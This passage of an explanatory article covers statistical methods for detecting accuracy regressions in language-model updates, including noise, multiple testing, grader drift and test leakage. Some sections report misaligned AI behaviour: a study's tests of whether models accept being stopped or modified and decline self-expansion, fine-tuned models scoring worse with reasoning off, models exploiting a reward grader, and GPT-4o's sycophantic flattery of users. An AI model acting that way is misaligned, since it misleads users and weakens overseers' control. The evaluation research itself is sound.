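| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging also helped Wang compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Wang tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, and run B scored higher than run A throughout. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. Pairing gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7 (two-sided p-value about 0.09). When Wang also averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the z-score rose to 3.5 (p-value about 0.0005).

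With prediction noise alone, averaging five results would have multiplied the z-score by √5, giving 3.8. The actual z-score is close to that because the data noise was small, with a standard error about a sixth of that from prediction noise. The accompanying website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives an even smaller share for this benchmark, with 0.22 points of data noise against a total of 1.9.

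Averaging accuracy over checkpoints requires no extra testing if the developer already tests them all, but it makes sudden changes look smaller. If accuracy falls by 5 points at the latest of five checkpoints, the average falls by only 1 point. Asking the latest checkpoint each question five times avoids this but requires five times as many answers.

### From coding tasks to factual questions

The formula applies to any test, but the mix of the two kinds of noise has to be measured. None of Wang's worked examples splits the noise for a factual test. Short factual answers may have less prediction noise than long programs, in which one early choice can change everything that follows. Different answers add prediction noise only if their scores differ. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, but all three were wrong, so its accuracy on that question didn't vary.

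Factual tests also tend to have more questions, so they can detect smaller differences between models. *Eval-Arena*, an earlier project by Wang and others, compared thousands of pairs of models. The threshold for statistical significance was a difference of 1.1 to 1.3 points on Natural Questions (3,610 questions) and 0.5 to 0.7 points on TriviaQA (11,313 questions), compared with 4.9 to 9.8 points on HumanEval. The models date from 2024 or before, but much of the gap between these thresholds comes from the number of questions.

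*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports results for nine models, each run 20 times on maths problems. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on sets of 30 and 40 problems. The 15 looks too high and may be a range, because prediction noise on 30 independent answers can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even so, a single run on 30 or 40 problems can't reveal a drop of a few points.

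Stable scores between runs can also be misleading. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and video, ran one model three times and found standard deviations below 0.5 points. It warns against using that figure to compare models, because all three runs used the same questions and so the figure leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

### A rule of thumb for the total

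With one answer per question, Wang found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. The standard error of the difference is then about

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

for N questions. Since the paired variance is nearly equal to the flip rate when the drop is small, the rule also predicts flip rates, about 24% at 60% accuracy and 16% at 80%.

The rule's derivation assumes that both versions have the same chance u of getting a particular question right, so they disagree on it with probability 2u(1 − u). Wang also assumes that u varies between questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts u near 0 or 1 for most questions. The average of 2u(1 − u) is then exactly p(1 − p). If every question were equally hard, it would be twice that, 2p(1 − p). Wang found noise closer to this higher level on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU when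 models scored little better than guessing.

The rule can also overestimate the noise, especially between two nearly identical versions. For the Llama model with an 8-bit cache that Kübler and colleagues tested, it predicts a flip rate of 24%, but the actual rate was 9%, so the standard error would be 1.6 times too large. An early checkpoint may be just as close to the model it started from. The rule is useful for planning a test, but the test itself should use the actual flips. Wang checked the rule only on tests that score answers as correct or not, so a developer who uses the penalised score has to estimate its variance separately.

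### How many answers to each question

If D is the paired data variance, P the paired prediction variance and K the number of answers each version gives to each question, then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{D + P/K}{N}}$$

On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang found that the prediction noise was about twice the data noise in standard errors, so P was about 4D. Suppose the same ratio holds for 1,000 factual questions with a flip rate of 20%, so that D = 0.04 and P = 0.16:

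| Answers per question | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 0.63 | 1.6 |

It is sensible to stop at K = P/D, which is 4 here, because the two kinds of noise are then equal and more answers can lower the standard error by at most 29%. More repetition would be worthwhile in the SWE-bench training runs, where P was about 36 times D.

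For the same number of replies, asking new questions lowers the standard error more than repeating old ones. Asking 4,000 questions once each gives a standard error of 0.71 points. Matching that with 1,000 questions would take 16 answers to each, or 16,000 replies. But good factual questions take a lot of work to write and check, so it is easier to collect extra answers to short questions already in the set.

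To estimate P, the developer calculates s(1 − s)K/(K − 1) for each version on each question, where s is the share of right answers, then adds the two versions' values and averages the sums over the questions. D is the variance of the differences between the two versions' average scores, minus P/K, which corrects for the prediction noise still in those averages. In one of Wang's checks with five answers per question, skipping this subtraction made the estimate of the data variance wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

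Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and the other with a 61% chance. Enough repetition would always reveal the difference, so the developer needs to decide in advance how large a drop is worth acting on.

### Why a fixed random seed doesn't help

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices, can make an unchanged model repeat its answers. Wang calls this brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. An update changes the probabilities slightly, so the same random choices can lead to a different answer. Some of the difference between two checkpoints may therefore be due to chance, even with the same seed.

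A fixed seed also doesn't make the old version's answers typical. If that seed gives the old version a score 2 points above its average, later checkpoints will on average look 2 points worse than they are. Running the old version again with the same seed would reproduce the lucky score and make it look reliable.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, has a different drawback because it can turn prediction noise, which averaging can reduce, into data noise, which it can't. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but the larger part changed from prediction noise at 0.8 to data noise at 0.2.

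### Training runs that differ only in seed

Training also involves random choices. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the seed that set their initial values. The standard deviation between runs was 0.60 points on Natural Questions and 0.45 on TriviaQA, so two runs typically differ by about 0.85 points (√2 × 0.60) on Natural Questions.

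By the rule of thumb, the paired standard error there is only about 0.62 points at the models' final accuracy of 16%, so significant differences between pairs of runs should appear more than 5% of the time. Wang's analysis of pairs of training seeds found that they did. On HellaSwag, significant differences were rarer than expected by chance. This also fits the results of Madaan and colleagues, whose runs typically differ by 0.30 points on that test, compared with a standard error of about 0.46.

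A significant difference between two seeds may be real, because one run may have learned more facts than the other. The paired test is enough to judge whether a particular checkpoint is worse than the old model, but showing that a new reward makes models worse requires training several models with each reward. With three runs per reward and a standard deviation of 0.60 points between runs, the standard error of the difference is 0.60 × √(2/3), or 0.49 points. Asking more questions doesn't reduce the part of that error that comes from the seeds.

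All these runs were pretraining runs. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own sampled answers, which adds another source of chance, so the figures may be different. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), which also used pretraining runs, suggests an indicator that takes less compute. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run also varied more between runs with different seeds (R² = 0.82) or a different order of training data (R² = 0.86). Variation between neighbouring checkpoints can therefore show which benchmarks are unstable, although it doesn't directly measure the variation between runs.

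### Twenty tests, one false alarm

Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on a model that hasn't changed, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Tests of successive checkpoints usually aren't independent. If the developer compares all 20 with one stored set of answers from the old version, any luck in those answers affects every comparison. The correlation between any two comparisons is then 0.5, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 34%. The average is still one false alarm per 20 tests, so false alarms come in clusters. If the old version scored high by luck, several checkpoints in a row can look worse, and the developer may mistake the later alarms for confirmation of the first.

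Asking the old version each question 20 times lowers the correlation between the checkpoints' comparisons with it to about 0.05, if each checkpoint answers once. The developer only has to do this once, because the old version doesn't change. Comparing each checkpoint with the one before it still leaves about a 66% chance of a false alarm, because a checkpoint that scores well by luck makes the next one look worse.

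Two corrections are common when the developer has all the p-values. Both sort them from smallest to largest. The Holm correction compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Xu and Wu applied to single questions, controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among all alarms. It finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and flags that result and all smaller ones. For five tests:

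| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm flags the first two results, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four. Holm is the better choice if one alarm is enough to stop training. Benjamini–Hochberg is acceptable if an alarm only leads someone to read a few dozen replies, because a few false alarms then do little harm.

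Neither correction works well during training, because the developer has to judge the third checkpoint before the twentieth exists. A simple solution is to plan for 20 tests and allow each a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. The threshold then rises from 1.645 to 2.81 standard errors, and the minimum detectable drop grows by 47%.

### Looking at the results as they arrive

Stopping as soon as an ordinary p-value falls below 5% also causes false alarms, because each look is another chance for one. A sequential test accounts for these repeated looks. The developer asks the questions in random order and tracks the flips. Suppose half of the flips are losses if nothing has changed, and 60% are losses after a harmful update. Starting at 1, a running ratio is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each loss and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each gain. If nothing has changed, the chance that the ratio ever reaches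 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer looks.

This test has lower power than an exact test run once at the end. In the earlier example with 70 losses and 45 gains, the ratio ends at about 15, so this test raises no alarm unless the ratio passed 20 along the way. The exact test gave a p-value of 0.013.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies a test of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test, to AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. It can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail", which keeps developers from taking the lack of an alarm in a small test as proof that nothing is wrong. Bhardwaj reports that it needed 78% fewer trials, but the experiments covered only three scenarios. The saving matters most when a single trial costs several dollars, and short factual questions cost less than that.

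The guarantee covers one comparison between two versions, and it may not hold when a series of checkpoints is compared with the same stored answers from the old version. If the old version got a question right by luck, each checkpoint will tend to get it wrong, so the later flips are no longer like fair coin tosses. A sequential test across checkpoints also needs fresh answers from the old version.

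### Slow drift and the fixed reference

Suppose each of ten successive checkpoints is 0.5 points less accurate than the one before. On 1,000 questions with a 10% flip rate, the standard error is 1 point, so a test against the previous checkpoint has only a 13% chance of detecting each drop. The test's false-alarm rate is 5%, so the developer could reasonably dismiss an occasional alarm as noise. A test of the tenth checkpoint against the starting model would detect the total loss of 5 points about 97% of the time, even if the flip rate had risen to 20%.

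The developer should therefore compare each checkpoint with both its predecessor and a fixed reference. The first comparison helps to find when a drop began, and the second shows how much accuracy the model has lost in total. The model from before the update is a good reference. If the project has several updates, the developer should also keep the last released version as a reference, because small losses could otherwise build up unnoticed from one update to the next.

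The best-scoring checkpoint so far is a poor baseline for judging later ones, because part of its lead is probably luck. Among 20 equally good checkpoints with independent errors, the highest score is on average 1.9 standard errors too high. Later checkpoints would therefore seem worse even if nothing had changed. The developer can correct for this by retesting the chosen checkpoint with newly generated answers, preferably to new questions.

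A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for small drops that last. At checkpoint t, let z be the measured drop from the reference, divided by its standard error. The chart keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

The 0.5 allowance pulls the total back towards zero when the model hasn't changed. With the alarm set at 4, an unchanged model triggers a false alarm about once every 340 checkpoints, so the chance of one over 20 checkpoints is around 5%. A lasting drop of one standard error adds an average of 0.5 to the total at each checkpoint and triggers the alarm after about eight checkpoints. Separate tests at the 0.25% level would have a 25% chance of detecting the same drop within eight checkpoints.

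These figures assume that the errors at different checkpoints are independent, which requires a precise reference score. Data noise can also cause a false alarm. If an update replaces some facts with an equal number of others, the test questions may happen to cover more of the lost facts than the new ones. The score then stays lower at every later checkpoint, and the chart keeps adding the difference until it raises an alarm. Periodically drawing a new sample of questions prevents this, provided the reference model answers them too.

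### Combining several benchmarks

A developer who tests each checkpoint on several benchmarks needs a way to combine the results. Kübler and colleagues propose three. The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and runs the exact test on the totals. The max-drop test calculates

$$z_i = \frac{b_i - c_i}{\sqrt{b_i + c_i}}$$

for each benchmark, where b is the number of losses and c the number of gains, and keeps the largest value. It then replaces every flip with a coin toss, many times over, and counts how often the largest value is at least as high. Fisher's method takes the p-value from each of the T benchmarks and adds them up as

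$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i$$

If nothing has changed and the benchmarks are independent, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom.

Suppose a factual benchmark has 65 losses and 35 gains, and nine other benchmarks have 50 of each. The factual benchmark alone gives a p-value of 0.002. The pooled test combines all ten into 515 losses and 485 gains, which gives a p-value of 0.18. Fisher's method gives about 0.25 because the nine benchmarks with no net change weaken the evidence from the factual one. Of the three combined tests, only the max-drop test detects the drop, with a p-value of about 0.02. In simulations, Kübler and colleagues likewise found that the max-drop test was best when one benchmark got worse and the pooled test was best when all of them did. Fisher's method was in between in both cases.

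The pooled test is especially risky after reinforcement learning, because gains on one benchmark can cancel losses on another. If the other nine benchmarks in the example each had 45 losses and 55 gains, perhaps because training had improved the model's reasoning, the total would be 470 losses and 530 gains. The pooled test would show an improvement despite the drop in accuracy on factual questions.

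The max-drop test can also miss a loss confined to one benchmark. With 20 benchmarks, the worst result needs a p-value of about 0.0026, and a benchmark with only eight flips can't reach that even if all eight are losses. A benchmark's overall score can likewise hide a loss in one subject. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that the ranking of models varies substantially between the subjects of MMLU. Treating each subject as a separate benchmark helps find such losses but makes the threshold stricter for every benchmark. It also changes the results of the max-drop test and Fisher's method, though not of the pooled test, so the developer should choose the groups before seeing the scores.

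The three tests gave different results for one real model, a Llama with 8-bit weights and 16-bit calculations. It lost 17 correct answers and gained 4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, but lost 577 and gained 549 across all six benchmarks. The pooled p-value was 0.21, compared with 0.014 for the max-drop test and 0.013 for Fisher's method. Kübler and colleagues call a drop significant if any of the three p-values is below 5%, so they count this model as worse. That rule can raise the false-alarm rate to 15%, although the rate stayed lower in their simulations. They also tested six compressed versions of this Llama, and correcting for that by multiplying 0.013 by six gives about 0.08, which is above the 5% threshold. The GPQA result is a reason to retest the model, but it is weak evidence of a real loss.

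If factual accuracy matters most, the developer can give it a separate test with its own share of the 5%, or a larger weight in a combined one. Wang suggests adding up the benchmarks' z-scores with weights w:

$$z = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

In the example with ten benchmarks, the factual one has a z-score of 3 and the rest have 0. Equal weights give a combined z-score of 0.95, about the same result as pooling. Giving the factual benchmark three times the weight of each of the others raises the combined z-score to 2.1 and lowers the one-sided p-value to about 0.02. The developer has to fix the weights in advance, since choosing them after seeing the scores would also create false alarms.

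## Checking the questions and the grader

The tests described so far depend on each answer being graded correctly. If the grader has changed between two runs, or the reference answers are wrong, asking more questions only makes a wrong conclusion look more certain. Kaplan borrows a remedy from laboratories, where technicians check a scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing an object of known mass.

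Kaplan's test measures behaviour rather than factual accuracy. It records how often a model declines to expand its own resources (the "self-interest" battery), accepts being stopped or modified by its operator (the "oversight" battery), and refuses harmful requests. The first two batteries have 30 questions each, in six wordings, and the third has 35. A developer can apply the same checks to a factual test, but the numbers will differ.

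### An unchanged model and a deliberately damaged one

In the null test, Kaplan compared two samples of answers from the same model with the same settings, so the true difference was zero. He did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance. The interval excluded zero once for oversight and never for harmful requests.

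A developer can check for false alarms by running the old version through the whole factual test twice, but one comparison is weak evidence. If the standard errors are too small and the false-alarm rate is really 15%, a single comparison will still show no significant difference 85% of the time. The two runs should also differ in anything that will differ in practice, such as the server. The score of Kaplan's unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

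A test that never detects a change would also pass the null test, so Kaplan induced changes of known strength. He fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100%. He used the version of each model trained only on correct answers as the reference, because fine-tuning itself has side effects. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

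To check a factual test, the developer could fine-tune copies of the old version on data with known proportions of false answers. A check that takes less compute starts with 1,000 saved replies. The developer replaces 30 correct answers with false ones in the same style, and the grader and the statistics should then show a drop of about 3 points. The developer can also replace abstentions with wrong guesses to check whether the test would detect a model that has started to guess.

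Kaplan also split the noise in the self-interest comparisons between the grader and the model. Grading the same replies twice showed that the grader contributed only 2–16% of the variance. Most of the rest came from the model's random variation, so more questions would improve precision more than a better grader would. These are the smallest changes that the test would detect 80% of the time, in percentage points, for three typical comparisons:

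| | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

The 3.2 is low because Qwen with reasoning gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, which leaves little room for variation. A factual test with accuracy near 50% leaves more room, but it usually has far more than 30 questions.

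### Reasoning on and off

Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned Qwen models with their step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The self-interest rows give the change from the reference in percentage points, and the medical rows give the share of harmful answers to 240 new medical questions:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
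| Self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

At 75%, a model would have passed a test with reasoning on despite being 30 points worse with reasoning off. The medical answers, the closest thing in the study to a test of facts, follow the same pattern.

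One likely explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so training mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning also moved all the models' scores towards the top of the scale, which left less room for differences, but Kaplan considers a 30-point gap too large for that to be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning often trains a model while it reasons, so a factual regression could instead appear only with reasoning on. Since nobody can tell in advance, it makes sense to run a factual test with reasoning on and off, especially if customers can switch it off.

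The limit on reasoning length matters too. After fine-tuning on correct advice, Qwen reached its limit before answering at least once on 30% of the questions. Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again, which he suspects hid part of the change. In a factual test, unfinished replies should be counted separately, because discarding them could remove the questions that are hardest for the model.

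### Showing that accuracy held

Suppose an update changes measured accuracy by −0.35 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.5 to +0.8. The interval includes zero, so the drop isn't statistically significant. But accuracy may still have fallen by more than 1 point, because the interval also includes a drop of 1.2 points. The developer can claim only that a drop of more than 1.5 points is unlikely.

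Equivalence testing requires the developer to show that accuracy held, rather than assume it did because no drop was detected. The developer chooses a margin, here 1 point, and claims that accuracy held only if the whole 90% interval for the change lies between −1 and +1. The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests, one against a large drop and one against a large gain, each at the 5% level. A 90% interval of −1.5 to +0.8 doesn't support the claim, and with the same measured change, the developer would need about three times as many questions to support it. If −1.5 to +0.8 were a 95% interval instead, the 90% interval would run from about −1.3 to +0.6, which is still too wide.

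A developer who is concerned only about drops can require just that the lower limit stay above −1. If nothing has changed and the flip rate is 10%, about 6,200 questions give an 80% chance of passing. Requiring both limits would take about 8,600 questions for the same chance.

The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe limits calculated afterwards as exclusion bounds, which rule out larger effects but don't establish equivalence. Kaplan's limits are exclusion bounds. With reasoning on, he puts the model trained on 75% harmful answers within 3 points of the reference on self-interest. That range doesn't include variation between servers, and it doesn't apply to the same model with reasoning off.

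### When only the grader changes

Several 2026 studies kept the texts fixed and changed only the grading model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had successive models score the same 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000:

| Change of grader | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
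| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two cohorts would have seen scores fall by 133 points even if both cohorts wrote equally well. Calibrating each grader on 100 essays scored by people removed this false decline on average. Four of the five shifts could be detected reliably by having both graders score the same 20 essays, but the 19-point shift required about 100 essays.

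Zhang and Yang found that newer graders aren't always stricter. On a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals, Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 selected proposals and 0.73 on a larger set. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. Adjusting the average can correct for a grader that has become uniformly stricter, but it can't recover differences between items that the grader now scores the same.

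Grading short factual answers takes much less judgement than grading essays or proposals. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 factual replies. Most disagreements involved replies that the Gemini grader had labelled partly correct or "other". But if all the disagreements went in one direction, they would shift a score by 1.8 points, which is as large as many of the drops a developer is trying to detect.

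The remedy is to save every reply and, when the grader changes, have one grader mark both versions' replies again. Comparing the new version's marks with the old version's stored marks would mix the effect of the model update with that of the grader change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses a single grading model for all the models it ranks and averages three grades per reply. Averaging reduces the grader's inconsistency but not its bias. A fixed grader may become unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did partway through Sunkavalli's study, so an open model that the developer stores locally is safer.

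In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the grader matters much more than Kaplan's 2–16% suggests. On a safety benchmark, the choice among three grading models accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. The two results are compatible because Kaplan had one grader mark the same replies twice, which reveals the grader's inconsistency but not its bias.

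In two of Messing's applications, standard errors that ignored the choice of grader and prompt were 53–70% too small, so a reported standard error of 1 point should have been between 2.1 and 3.3 points. More data made the intervals less trustworthy because they kept shrinking around a biased value. With 2,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of replies, 95% intervals based on one grader and one prompt contained the average over all graders and prompts only 78% of the time.

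These figures are for separate scores. When two versions share a grader and a prompt, much of this error cancels out in the difference between their scores. Any tendency of the grader to give higher scores to one version's style remains, and Messing's model doesn't include that.

### How one grader can hide a regression

Let a be a model's true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of all other replies that it wrongly accepts. The measured accuracy is

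$$m = s\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

If s and f are the same for both versions, the measured change is (s − f) times the true change. With s = 0.97 and f = 0.05, a true drop of 3 points would be measured as about 2.8. Constant errors therefore make a regression look smaller but don't create one. Kaplan's medical grader recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful, so the true figure behind the 54% in the table above could be about 70%.

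Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel as long as they are the same before and after the change, and cites the null test as direct evidence. But both samples in a null test have the same style, so the test can't show whether the biases still cancel after an update changes how the model writes.

Suppose an update makes answers longer, and the grader is more likely to accept a false answer surrounded by correct details. To keep the example simple, the model never abstains and the grader accepts every right answer:

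| 1,000 questions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 560 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 440 |
| Wrong answers that the grader accepts | 8 (2%) | 48 (11%) |
| Measured accuracy | 60.8% | 60.8% |

The true drop of 4 points does not show up in the results. Regrading both versions with the same grader or asking ten times as many questions would not change that.

People have to check some of the replies without knowing which version wrote them. Among 200 accepted answers from each version, they would expect to find about 3 false ones from the old version and 16 from the new. If they also check rejected answers, they can estimate s and f for each version and calculate a = (m − f)/(s − f), which gives the correct 60% and 56% here. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes these error rates in its estimates, and warns of bias when a grader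 is more accurate on some parts of a test than on others.

A clearer grading prompt can reduce the problem. Haas and colleagues told SimpleQA's grader to judge only the part of a reply that directly answers the question. If a reply lists several possible answers without choosing one, the grader now counts it as an abstention.

A simple program can replace the grading model and apply the same rule in every run, but like the grading model, it can favour longer answers. The program in *The Future of Facts* (2026) accepts any reply that contains the reference answer. This worked well there because the answers were invented names such as "Hoibalbali", which a model is very unlikely to produce by accident. If the answers were real dates, a long reply that mentioned five years would be more likely to include the right one.

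### Wrong and outdated answers

The reference answers can also be wrong. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues corrected faulty answers and removed ambiguous questions and near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

They also added acceptable ranges for numerical answers. The original grader rejected the claim that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282. The new range, 8,199 to 8,365, includes that figure. Adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. A developer who changed the answer key between two runs could mistake such a gain for an improvement in the model.

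Haas and colleagues kept the set difficult by preferring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. This biases the set against those three models, as TruthfulQA's filter did against GPT-3. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower than on the original set, probably partly for this reason. A regression test built from the old version's mistakes has the same problem. Some of those mistakes happened by chance, so even an identical new version would seem to have improved.

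A faulty reference answer usually affects both versions equally, but it can distort the comparison when the update changes the model's answer to that question. If the key still names a former record holder and the new version has learned the current one, the test counts the improvement as a loss. SimpleQA's rule against answers that change over time doesn't protect against sources that were wrong from the start. Wei and colleagues estimated a 3% error rate, which would make about 130 of SimpleQA's questions faulty. A net loss of only 52 answers is a drop of 1.2 points, which the test can detect at a flip rate of 10%.

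*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found such errors in fact-checking benchmarks efficiently by using four language models to flag doubtful labels and people to confirm them. In a regression test, people can start with the flips, since only these affect the difference in accuracy. They should check gains as well as losses, because correcting errors only among the losses would make any update look better. The developer can then regrade both versions' saved replies with the corrected key.

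### Questions that leak into training

An update can also raise a test score because its reward data contained the test questions. Suppose the old version answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 50 of the 1,000 later appear among the training prompts:

| Right answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 leaked questions | 20 | 48 |
| 950 other questions | 380 | 352 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |

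Accuracy on the other questions fell by about 3 points, but total accuracy is unchanged. Comparing the versions question by question doesn't remove the new version's advantage from practice, because the old version had no such practice. Messing cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that training on Chatbot Arena data improved results on similar data by up to 112%, without matching gains on other benchmarks.

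Searching the reward data for test questions and their paraphrases finds some leaks. A private question set guards against the rest, as long as its questions and replies stay out of the training data. If accuracy rises on public questions but not on private ones of similar difficulty, leakage is a likely explanation.

Developers also shouldn't use the private set to choose which checkpoint to release, because the winner's score is partly luck. Messing projects that a developer who enters 27 equally good models on Chatbot Arena and reports only the best would gain about 10 points on the site's rating scale with 3,464 human votes per model, the median at launch. In a smaller sample, with a median of 163 comparisons per model, the gain was about 45 points. The test's grader also shouldn't supply the reward during training, because the model may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

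Even a private question set becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers learn from each result and adjust the next update. They could replace a quarter of the questions each time and run the old version on the new questions too. If the new version does worse than the old one on the replacements but about as well on the retained questions, the retained ones may have leaked.

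## GPT-4o and Claude in 2025: when to investigate or stop a release

Even with sound questions and a reliable grader, a developer has to decide whether a drop in accuracy justifies delaying an update. In two cases from 2025, measurements alone weren't enough to decide what to do. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had done well in testing, then withdrew it within days. Anthropic took weeks to trace complaints about Claude to faults in how it ran its models. Neither company had measured a rise in hallucinations, but a developer with an ambiguous factual accuracy score faces the same decision.

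### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

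The evidence before the release was mixed. Offline tests, which developers run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small group of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no score to weigh against the users' approval, and it released the update.

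The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because such tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on those ratings. A model trained to get approval should get more of it in a test, whether or not its replies are better. The testers' impression was too vague to justify blocking the release, but it was a good reason to write a few hundred prompts that invite flattery and compare the two versions on them.

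The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had enough evidence of a problem to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. Many of them could recognise flattery, but someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell a false date from a true one, so a factual regression could go unnoticed for much longer.

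Until then, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases. It now promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It didn't state how large an increase in hallucinations would justify blocking a release.

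### Three faults outside the model

In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company traces a decline in Claude's replies to its infrastructure. None of the three faults came from training:

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Very unlikely words became probable, such as Thai characters in an English reply | 25 August | 2 September |
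| The software that chooses the next word sometimes dropped the most probable one | 25–26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The third fault could easily be mistaken for lost knowledge. If the right name or date is the model's most probable next word and the software drops it, the model outputs a less likely word instead.

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made it worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. If a misrouted factual question is 50 percentage points less likely to get a right answer, average accuracy falls by 0.4 points at the first rate and 8 points at the second. Even SimpleQA, with a minimum detectable drop of 1.2 points at a 10% flip rate, would probably miss the 0.4-point drop. It would easily detect the 8-point drop, but only if someone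 ran it at the right time and on the affected servers.

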